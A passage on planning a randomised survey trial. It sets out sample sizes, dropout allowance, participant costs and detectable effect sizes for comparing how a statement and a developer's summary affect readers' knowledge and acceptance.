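| Knowledge, statement or nothing | 480 | 2,500 |
| Knowledge, statement or developer's summary | 1,340 | 6,900 |
| Choice, a five-point shift among readers | 1,540 | 7,900 |

The first trial should therefore show the pages directly to about 1,600 people per group, which is enough for every comparison in the middle column. If the statement does no better than the developer's summary even then, there is little point in paying for a larger trial in which most people ignore both.

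Researchers also have to allow for dropouts. In the 2026 persuasion study, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in the attitude experiments (69 percent) answered the follow-up, most of them after many months. At that rate, the trial would need to start with about 2,300 people per group, or 6,900 in all, to have 1,600 left in each. Three 15-minute surveys at £12 an hour would cost roughly £55,000 in participant pay, about as much as the panel itself.

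Even this trial would measure effects on acceptance less precisely than effects on knowledge. If 40 percent of participants are on the losing side, each group would have only 640 losers, and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect would be about 0.16 standard deviations. If a statement made losers only slightly more willing to accept the result, the trial would probably miss the effect.
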